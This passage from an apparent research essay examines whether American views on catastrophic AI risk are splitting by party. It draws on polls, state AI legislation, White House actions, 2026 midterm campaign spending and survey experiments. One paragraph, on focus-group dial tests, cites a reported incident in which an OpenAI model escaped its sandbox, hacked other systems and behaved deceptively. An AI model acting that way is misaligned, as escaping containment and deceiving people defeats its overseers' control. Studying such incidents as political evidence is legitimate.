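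Some companies' reputations have become more partisan than others. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, which had clashed with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models, had a gap of only 1 point. It ranked 15th of 100 companies, while OpenAI ranked 68th. John Gerzema, the head of The Harris Poll, said that the AI firms other than Anthropic had shifted to the right.

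A company's name could therefore work as a weak party label when its chief executive warns about AI. But low trust in AI companies in both parties limits the effect. In the Demand Progress poll, 78% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans distrusted AI companies to give safety enough weight. By September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies.

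### Which party people prefer on AI

Pollsters disagree about which party has the advantage on AI. In April, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. In September, a New York Times/Siena poll put Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%, as Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. Both leads were within the margin of error. A few days later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters.

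In the New York Times and Siena poll, AI was the only issue on which Republicans led. Democrats were 7 points ahead on the economy and on immigration. By age, Republicans trailed by 32 points among voters under 30 but led by 15 points among those aged 45 to 64.

A simpler reason for the conflict is that many people have no preference, and most of these questions push them to name one. In the poll that Labow describes, respondents could say that neither party would do a good job, and 39% did. Only 23% trusted the Democrats more, and 21% the Republicans. Someone who trusts neither party but has to pick one may choose the party she generally votes for or has heard from most recently. Small differences in the sample or question order could then put either party ahead.

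According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. *Trump and AI* reports that 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. Among Democrats, 86% disapproved of his AI policy.

When pollsters asked whether Trump gave priority to innovation or to safety, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% did not know, though 73% of Republicans put safety first themselves. A clear cue from Trump could therefore still give new information to the 58% who did not know his view or thought he put safety first.

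### Questions that name a party

Preemption is a federal law or order that stops US states from making their own AI rules. It is the best issue for studying how a label in a question changes the answers, because several pollsters asked about it in late 2025. Republicans in Congress were then considering adding it to the yearly military spending bill. The Senate had rejected an earlier version by 99 votes to 1.

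Every row below comes from the Demand Progress poll except the second, which comes from the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* on preemption. That poll, which the think tank ran with YouGov, compares Harris voters with Trump voters.

| Question | Parties named? | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should states be able to make their own AI laws? | No | Yes | 57 | 47 | 10 |
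| Should Congress block state AI rules in a military spending bill? | No | Opposed | 70 | 43 | 27 |
| Whose argument about adding it to the military bill is better? | Yes | The Democrats' | 65 | 32 | 33 |
| What should Democrats do if Republicans insist on adding it? | Yes | Refuse to support the bill | 71 | 18 | 53 |
| Whom would you blame if the fight delayed the bill? | Yes | Republicans | 79 | 16 | 63 |

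Questions that named the parties produced much larger gaps, but they were hardly about AI. Asking whom to blame for a delay, for example, mainly measures opinions of the parties. The 63-point gap is therefore a poor measure of division over AI policy, because it reflects little more than how many people generally side with one party.

The institute's question named no party, but 70% of Harris voters opposed preemption, compared with 43% of Trump voters. Part of this 27-point gap comes from uncertainty, because 32% of Trump voters had no opinion, twice the share among Harris voters. Among people with an opinion, 83% of Harris voters and 63% of Trump voters were opposed, a gap of 20 points. The institute, which argued against preemption, wrote that majorities across parties rejected it. Opponents were the largest group of Trump voters, but not a majority.

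Two questions in a Demand Progress poll come closer to isolating the effect of Trump's name on Democrats. The pollsters first asked all respondents how they would react if their member of Congress supported a bill blocking state AI laws. Among Democrats, 47% said they would be less likely to vote for the member and 28% said more likely. The pollsters later told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans in Congress were the main people proposing the bill, and asked how they would react to a Democratic member who supported it. This time 61% said they would be less likely to support the member and 15% said more likely.

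Research on out-party cues would predict a change in this direction, and 14 points is a large effect for one sentence. But the second question also specified a Democratic member, which suggests disloyalty to the party, and the same people answered both questions in a fixed order, after several others on the subject. Demand Progress did not test the effect of Trump's name on Republicans in the same way, so the poll can't show whether it would have made them favor preemption.

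Party names may also affect answers to the questions that follow them. Near the end of the survey, after several questions about the parties' fight, 61% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans said states should be free to add to a minimum federal standard. That 23-point gap was more than twice as wide as the gap on a similar question near the start, before any party had been mentioned. Gennaioli and colleagues found that thinking about a political enemy pushes people's opinions apart, and this might be an example. The wider gap could also be due to the mention of a federal standard, which was not in the earlier question.

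### How firm these opinions are

Agreement between the parties means less if few people have thought about the subject. Jain reports that only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. While 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, 25% of all voters thought this and left AI off their list, so only about 2% thought this and listed it. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a political priority.

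Some of them may feel that nothing can be done about it, or doubt that any candidate would help. Others may have agreed with an alarming statement they had never considered before and would no longer agree with a week later. Similarly, most respondents to Kahan's nanotechnology survey gave opinions on a technology they had barely heard of. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 56% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats said they didn't know enough to say whether the people leading AI development represented their interests.

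Vague goals also attract agreement because people can support them without giving anything up. About eight in ten Americans told the pollsters in Labow's report that it was highly important to keep AI under human control. Hardly anyone would argue against that, and the parties differed little. They differed more when pollsters asked about goals that may conflict with safety, such as economic growth or beating China. The agreement on human control is real, but it doesn't show which of these goals voters would give up for it.

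People's beliefs about AI already form patterns that averages don't show. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on what AI will do to prices, product quality and jobs. They used latent class analysis, which looks for groups of people who tend to answer many questions alike, as Dolan (2026) describes in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. For example, people who expect AI to replace workers may also expect it to harm consumers, while those who expect it to help workers may also expect lower prices. The analysis sorts people only by their beliefs, not by age or income.

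Borwein and colleagues found four groups with different views on AI. One was very supportive, expecting AI to mostly assist workers and benefit consumers. Another saw it as a major threat that companies would use to replace people and save money. People who felt threatened favored measures to prevent or delay job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on some systems, while optimists preferred retraining and education. These beliefs lined up with party preferences, and the researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit the divisions.

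Their survey covered economic effects, so it provides little evidence about belief in catastrophe. It was also a single survey, so it can't show whether people took their view of AI from their party. But it weakens the idea that Americans have no structured opinions about AI for politicians to build on. A politician who wanted to make AI a party issue could start from people's fears about jobs, and a voter who joined the anti-AI side for that reason might later adopt its view of extinction too.

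Americans' opinions of AI scientists are less tied to politics than their opinions of climate scientists. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* uses a national panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025, who rated AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to the public. AI scientists had the worst ratings, mainly because people thought their work was causing unintended consequences. But political ideology and media habits predicted opinions of AI scientists much less well than opinions of climate scientists or of scientists in general. Ideology and these ratings also explained less of the variation in support for federal funding of AI research.

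Scientists who warn about AI can therefore expect some suspicion from both parties, whereas climate scientists can expect trust from one and suspicion from the other. Suspicion from both parties could weaken the warnings for everyone without dividing the parties. Or it could make the warnings more believable, because people who already think the field is careless have little reason to doubt an insider who says so. The panel ended in 2025, before most of the polls in which Democrats were far more worried than Republicans, so its members may now see AI scientists in more political terms.

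## Who is attaching party labels to AI

Voters mostly learn a party's position on a new issue from politicians, companies and campaign groups, who have to settle on a position first. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied American state legislators as they were forming their positions on AI. In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. They also examined the hearings, speeches and votes behind AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022.

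They examined four "partisan triggers" that can push legislators to vote with their party: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy field the issue falls into. None of the laws concerned catastrophic risk, so applying the triggers to it takes some guesswork.

### The problem and the remedy

In 2019 Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature considered a bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that the bias didn't exist or was only theoretical. The bill's Republican sponsor then stressed instead that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously. In Colorado's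 2021 debate over insurers' use of AI, the argument stayed on racial discrimination and the vote split along party lines.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the parties cooperate more easily when a technology seems to create a new problem than when it seems to worsen one they already fight about. In their survey, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. By this reasoning, catastrophic AI risk should be easy for the parties to cooperate on, because neither has a traditional position on losing control of machines. But Trump mostly defines the problem as a race with China, in which the danger is slowing down. A politician who accepts that definition can oppose most of what people worried about AI want without denying that a catastrophe is possible.

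The parties also differ over remedies. Among the Democratic legislators, 67% favored formal government regulation of AI. Among the Republicans, 38% favored it, 53% preferred less formal oversight and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties supported a law that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required employers that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. Some Republicans voted against it, although it carried no penalties.

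The early agreement may therefore have been what Jacobson and colleagues call a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted a light rule to avoid a heavier one, while Democrats saw it as a first step. The same could happen with AI safety. Both parties can support making companies publish safety plans, but a law that let the government block a new model would show how much they agree.

### The people in the debate and the field it falls into

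Republican legislators gave much more weight than Democrats to the views of private companies, but the parties were equally willing to hear from academics about AI's social and ethical effects. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported Colorado's insurance bill, while ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for radical changes. No academics testified. A year later, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and only two witnesses, both from the industry, opposed it. Some Republicans who had loudly opposed the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

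AI companies and their executives disagree about catastrophic risk, so a Republican who usually sides with business has no obvious side to take. But teachers' unions and a former Kamala Harris campaign official have joined the campaign against the industry, and their involvement could make AI safety look like a Democratic cause.

An issue can also take on the existing disputes of the policy field it joins. In the survey, 51% of Democratic legislators and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. For personalized recommendations on social media, the figures were 53% and 48%. Jacobson and colleagues describe "subsystem shopping", in which advocates look for the field where their proposal will meet the least resistance. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which helped keep it out of the usual dispute over crime.

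Most of the campaigning about AI in 2026 concerned data centers, the buildings full of computers that run it, though AI risk could become an issue of national security, labor policy or consumer protection. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (skeptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favor). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

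Environmental groups have taken up the issue too. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that a poll promoted by Climate Power showed Democrats with a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters. These groups' involvement links AI to climate change, which already divides the parties.

The study can't show which trigger matters most. Colorado's insurance bill combined an argument about race, a new regulation, a fight between business and civil rights groups, and a field where the parties already disagreed, so any of these might have caused the party-line vote. Only about 2% of the legislators answered the survey, and the researchers studied only bills that became law.

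### Signals from the White House and its Republican critics

On his first day back in office, President Trump repealed President Biden's 2023 order on AI oversight, which had required companies to share safety test results with the government. Soon afterward, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These actions linked the word "safety" to the previous administration.

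Conservatives have also applied "woke", their term of abuse for progressive attitudes on race and gender, to AI. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that required federal agencies to buy only models that met its standard of political neutrality. The order addressed bias in chatbots' answers, not catastrophic risk. But David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, also blamed "woke" politicians in Washington for rules that slowed the industry, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). If that use spreads, Republicans may come to associate any proposal for AI rules with "woke" politics.

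Republicans have resisted the White House most openly on preemption. In July 2025 nearly every Republican senator joined the 99 to 1 vote to remove a 10-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order in which he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, objected that an executive order could not override state legislation, and proposed his own AI rules.

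Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, joined a Democrat in proposing federal testing of advanced AI systems. Fortune (2025) reported that he and some other Republicans also worried about data centers raising electricity rates. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and still won his primary in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

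The administration has also fought with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among the AI industry's most prominent voices on catastrophic risk. Jewish World Review's *AI reshaping politics* traces the dispute to Anthropic's insistence on extra safeguards, which angered the Pentagon. In June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum that restricts suppliers' freedom to interrupt or change AI services the government relies on. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis, as summarized by Fudan University, linked that clause to the dispute. Republicans who know of the dispute have a reason to see Anthropic's warnings as coming from an opponent of the president, although the company's reputation hardly differed between the parties in spring 2026.

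On September 11, 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. Musk had spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024, so the request did not come only from Trump's opponents. Trump replied two days later that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

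Trump's policy has been less consistent than these remarks. In May he postponed an order on AI oversight because he feared it would make the United States lose its lead over China (The Star, *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China*, 2026). Less than two weeks later he signed a version that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if their developers agree. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interpreted this order and the June memorandum as a more cautious approach.

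On September 29 Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A Republican who followed the news that month would have learned both that Trump thought the dangers of AI were exaggerated and that he wanted companies audited for safety.

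### "Doomer" and other words

Trump's attacks on "doomers" that September gave the word its clearest link to a party so far. A few days earlier, Worrall (2026), *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong*, had used a similar phrase on a blog known for doubting climate science. But writers on the left mock the warnings too. In the left-wing Intercept, Lennard (2026), *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Meanwhile, *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an article in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

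So far, people on both sides have used these words mainly against company heads, which makes them less useful as party labels. A Republican who hears someone called a doomer can't safely assume that the person is a Democrat.

The Trump administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI and has told federal agencies to do the same, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, the kind many of them fear most. If Republicans come to associate the word with Trump's achievements, a warning about superintelligence could sound to them like an attack on him. Nobody has tested this, and the new usage may not catch on outside government.

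### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counted $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage sorted these groups by what their backers want. The Tech Right wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides the states' laws. The AI safety faction wants binding rules for the most advanced systems. The AI populists object mainly to who controls the technology and want to make the industry's money a political liability.

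| Faction | Main groups | Main backers | Spending | Results in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI | $27.9 million | Lost its three competitive races and won safe seats |
| AI safety | Public First network | Anthropic | $44.4 million, together with the populists | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
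| AI populists | Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Included in the figure above | All 11 of its targets lost |

The Public First network has no connection to the polling firm Public First, which ran Politico's poll on AI.

The populists' 11 targets included Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups opposed him. Nine of the 10 people targeted were Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so most of these candidates might have lost anyway. The safety network's results fit the same explanation. Four of its Democrats won, but only one of the five Republicans Gage names did, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. If voters had been rewarding support for AI safety, more of its Republicans should have won.

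In one Florida district, the Tech Right's network supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while the safety network supported his Republican opponent. A voter there who judged the parties' positions on AI from the advertising could easily have concluded that Republicans were more cautious.

Reporters often combine AI and cryptocurrency spending, so their totals can overstate what AI groups spent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, put the combined total at $250 million, including $170 million from crypto groups. White also warned that super PACs raise their win rates by giving small sums to candidates who were always going to win. An article that Rep. Lieu's office reposted during the primaries reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, but the network lost all three of its close races in November.

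Any effect of AI on voters should be easier to see in the primaries, because the candidates belong to the same party. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, and he lost his race for Congress. But Fortune (2026) reported that the winner was already the favorite and had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so this race doesn't settle the question either.

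Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, almost twice what all the AI super PACs spent, according to Newsweek. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her. The nickname was a clearer party label than "doomer" because it tied a Republican to data centers, which were unpopular. It contained no information about catastrophic risk.

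### Did AI move votes?

Gage reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the pollster Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal works for Republicans, found that only 1% named AI as what drove their vote. In an NBC poll in October, 3% considered data centers the country's most important issue.

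These figures are consistent, because a voter can call several issues major factors but can choose only one as the most important. Someone who voted mainly over the cost of living might blame data centers for part of her electricity bill and answer truthfully in all three polls. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes a version of this argument. It also acknowledges that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than other Democrats, and suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so the issue did less to set Democrats apart. Democrats may also have used the issue more in districts that were harder for them to win.

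CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters who opposed having a data center in their community voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still mostly voted for their own party's candidates. Local ballots give clearer evidence of views on data centers because people voted on them separately from candidates. The side that wanted to limit data centers won 40 of 41 local contests. In the discussion Mills reported on, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions had not voted very differently.

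AI probably mattered to many voters but decided few votes. The exit poll question combined AI with data centers, and the campaign had been mostly about electricity, water and tax breaks, so the 56% does not measure support for action on catastrophic risk.

### Mixed signals or the start of sorting

The record supports two readings. The first is that politicians disagree within each party, so voters have no stable label to follow. Hawley and DeSantis have opposed the White House on AI, Democrats fought each other over Bores, and both the Tech Right and the safety network funded candidates of both parties. The privacy association IAPP reported that the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar was negotiating an AI safety bill in September 2026 with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader.

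The other reading is that the public will now sort itself by party. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, so their leaders will decide which AI bills get a vote, and Trump can veto them. Each bill and veto would show voters where the parties stand. Republicans would then hear about AI's dangers mostly from Democrats, as they once did about climate change. Several of the Republican candidates the safety network had supported also lost in the midterms, which leaves fewer Republicans with an obvious reason to warn about those dangers.

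A president's support for AI doesn't always persuade his own voters. Trump wrote in August that communities which refuse data centers would end up "backwards and poor", but most Republicans still didn't want one nearby. People can judge a data center by its noise and their electricity bills, but they have no such experience of an AI catastrophe, so a leader's view could influence them more on that risk.

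The first reading currently describes catastrophic risk better, but data centers already divide the parties in Congress. It should become clearer before the 2028 election whether that division spreads to safety. The most informative event would be a vote on a bill that requires testing before release and lets the government stop a dangerous model. If a sizeable group of Republican senators voted for it against Trump's wishes, the sorting account would look weak. If almost none did, and Newsweek's scorecard showed the parties becoming as divided on safety as they are on data centers, the account would look right.

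The presidential primaries will be another test. A political analyst quoted by GZERO Media suggested watching whether a politician who emphasizes AI comes to dominate either party, as Trump did with trade. A Republican who won the nomination while warning about AI could reverse the expected label. Other informative signs would be the safety network ending its funding of Republicans, or politicians beginning to use "doomer" mainly against Democrats.

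Polls taken just before and after a major vote or veto could show whether the public is following its leaders. If it is, the party gap in belief about AI catastrophe should appear first among people who pay close attention to politics. A gap that grew equally among people who ignore politics would suggest another cause, such as a change in how they encounter AI at work.

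## Experiments on AI attitudes

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly attaches a party label to a warning of AI catastrophe. Trump's dismissal of the danger in September 2026 was a strong cue, but the whole country could hear it, so researchers had no comparison group of Republicans who missed it. The nearest experiments either name a party but contain no warning, or present an argument about AI without naming a party. In the clearest case of a party label weakening an argument, a chatbot argues about subjects such as rent control and trade deficits.

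### When a party misuses AI

For *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025) recruited 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents online in late June 2024. One group read about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive voters, such as by faking recordings of a candidate or running automated accounts that pose as citizens. Another group read about Republican candidates doing so, and a control group read nothing.

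All participants then said whether the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately for the time being. In the control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats agreed. Reading about deception significantly raised Democrats' support for a halt, whichever party did the deceiving. Partisans who read about their own side's deception also saw it as a violation of campaign norms, but neither they nor independents rated the deceiving party any lower.

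The news still affected Democrats' support for a halt when the deception was labeled Democratic, which suggests they did not dismiss it to protect their party. The label may have weakened the effect, but testing that would have required a group that read about the same deception with no party named. A few days earlier, the researchers had run a similar test with 1,985 other people, some of whom read about deception by campaigns in general. Support for a halt was 38% among those readers and 29% in the control group. But that sample resembled the electorate and the later one did not, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

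This experiment is weak evidence about how people treat warnings from the other party, because the party it names is the one that misused AI. A reader can be alarmed by what Democratic candidates did with AI without trusting Democrats, but she needs to trust them at least a little to be alarmed by their warning.

In the 2024 control group, Republicans were 11 points more likely than Democrats to want a halt. In the Politico poll of September 2026, Harris voters were 14 points more likely than Trump voters to want a pause. The questions and samples differed, but polls on general worry show the same reversal. In 2021, Noah Castelo and Adrian Ward reported that conservatives were less comfortable with AI than liberals and thought it riskier. They then tested whether moral reframing, which means arguing for something in terms of the audience's own values, could make conservatives less wary, though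 few people campaigning about AI risk today would consider that wariness the problem. Moral reframing changes the argument and does not use party labels.

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 voters for the Institute for Family Studies, most of whose work on AI has argued for tighter rules. They randomly assigned each respondent either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district, and one of three positions for that candidate to take: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting states' AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Respondents said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

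Voters on both sides favored candidates who wanted AI companies to be liable. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, voters of both parties turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption, but Republican candidates who supported it in other states did not lose support. Toscano and Stone advise treating people's reports about their own votes cautiously, though random assignment makes the comparisons between candidates sound.

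Toscano and Stone's experiment measures how a politician's position on AI changes respondents' opinion of the politician. They could also have measured how party labels affect belief by adding one question that asked respondents for their own view of preemption after they had read which party's candidate supported it.

### Arguments with no party attached

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, gave people political arguments about AI without naming a party. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some respondents read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician about the economic effects of AI and automation, and a control group read nothing. An optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. A pessimistic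 version predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. Respondents had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing, so they gave it more attention than most people give a speech.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements. The table shows the control group's answers and the effect of each statement, in percentage points.

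| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Would sign one of the petitions |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The arguments moved opinion in the direction they supported. But no statement made people more willing to sign a petition, and the optimistic and balanced ones made some people less willing. Stated willingness was a loose measure of action, since about 43% of all respondents said they would sign but only about 3% did so on the website.

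Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces polarization, by which they mean how often people chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition instead of the balanced one. The statements mostly influenced people who had initially held the opposite view. For example, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs. This may be partly because the questions were yes-or-no, so someone who already wanted intervention couldn't move further toward it.

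"Politicizing" here means only that a politician talks about the subject. Readers can't learn their own party's position from a statement by an unnamed party, so polarization might not fall if the party were named. Still, the fall is good evidence that arguments about AI alone don't divide people, at least when the subject is jobs. With nanotechnology, by contrast, balanced information was enough to divide readers.

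The researchers also found no significant difference between left-wing and right-wing respondents, but even a sample of 11,418 people may have been too small to detect one. The optimistic statement's effect of 2.6 points had a p-value of 0.033, which implies a standard error of about 1.2 points. If left and right each made up half the sample, the standard error of the difference between them would be twice that, about 2.4 points. The study could then reliably detect only a difference of about 7 points or more, which is larger than any statement's effect on demand for intervention.

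The effects didn't last. Two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again and found no difference in policy views between people who had read different statements. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump had won the presidential election and the German government had fallen. Battiston and colleagues also cite research finding that the effects of messages like theirs, which bring a subject to mind, fade faster than the effects of messages that give people new facts.

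Political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to Neuroscience News. Some participants saw headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about present threats such as discrimination. Adding a party's name to a random half of the catastrophe headlines would provide much of the missing evidence on how partisan labels affect beliefs about this risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, which suggests that a label experiment on this subject would start from a fairly small effect.

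A longer argument may do better. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard University. The median estimate of the probability of existential risk, if people develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after. The study had no control group, and people who go to a Harvard book talk on AI risk are unlikely to resemble the public. They may also have sensed what change the organizers hoped for. Still, the people who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their views the most. A party label would probably also influence them most, since they have little else to go on.

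### Changing the messenger

Experiments that vary facts about a messenger other than party give some idea of how much messengers matter. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a short text saying either that AI helps the environment or that its energy use harms it. Each text came from either a scientist or a journalist, at random, and a control group read neither text.

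Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The table shows how much each version changed ratings relative to that average.

| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content changed people's views a lot, but the messenger hardly mattered. Of the many outcomes the researchers measured, the messenger made a significant difference to only one, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and that could easily be chance. The messenger's small effect doesn't generalize to party labels, because the two messengers were very alike. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so readers who trusted scientists had the same reason to believe both. A scientist and a journalist also aren't political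 opponents in the way a Republican and a Democrat are.

The texts about energy use also made people expect AI to be worse for humanity in general, by 10.5 points on average, a statistically significant effect. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that consumers group very different technologies together as "AI". If voters do the same, Democrats who come to dislike AI because of electricity bills might also become more willing to believe that it could cause a catastrophe. The dispute over data centers could then widen the party gap on catastrophic risk, even if nobody argued about that risk. However, the survey asked about AI's effect on humanity, and people can expect a bad effect without expecting a disaster.

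Toscano and Stone asked voters how far they agreed with statements by five public figures, leaving out the names so that people would judge only the words. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo's call for AI developers to cultivate moral discernment, 44% with Senator Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man, and 32% with investor Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing civilization has created. Showing the names to a random half of respondents would have measured how a Republican senator's name affects agreement with an attack on AI. Because no one saw the names, the results show only that Hawley's words can appeal to people who don't know they are his.

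Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests, in which small groups turn a dial to show how they feel as they listen to a script. Conservative and liberal men and women took part in separate groups. The late July 2026 script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which failed with conservatives. For the August round, the firm replaced the three names with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (a closed testing environment), hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident. The firm reports that the story had a sizable effect and that the new script worked with both conservatives and liberals.

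The incident might have persuaded conservatives because they no longer had to trust three company heads. How much a warning is worth depends on who gives it, but an actual event is evidence whoever mentions it. But Engagious changed other things too. The new script admitted that AI risk can sound like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. Engagious also did not assign people to scripts at random, and groups this small can differ by chance. The incident was also stronger evidence than the warnings, so it might have persuaded more people even if everyone had fully trusted the company heads. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling everyone the Hugging Face story and adding the three names for a random half.

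In the first round, participants also supported the firm's six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than the general idea of "more regulation." A partisan label that keeps someone from believing in the danger might therefore not affect their support for a particular rule.

### A party label on a chatbot

The best experiment on whether a label weakens an argument had ChatGPT make the argument. DiGiuseppe and Robison ran it with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026 (*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2026). Each participant held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control works as its supporters hope or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants rated their agreement with the belief before and after a three-round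 conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view while staying truthful.

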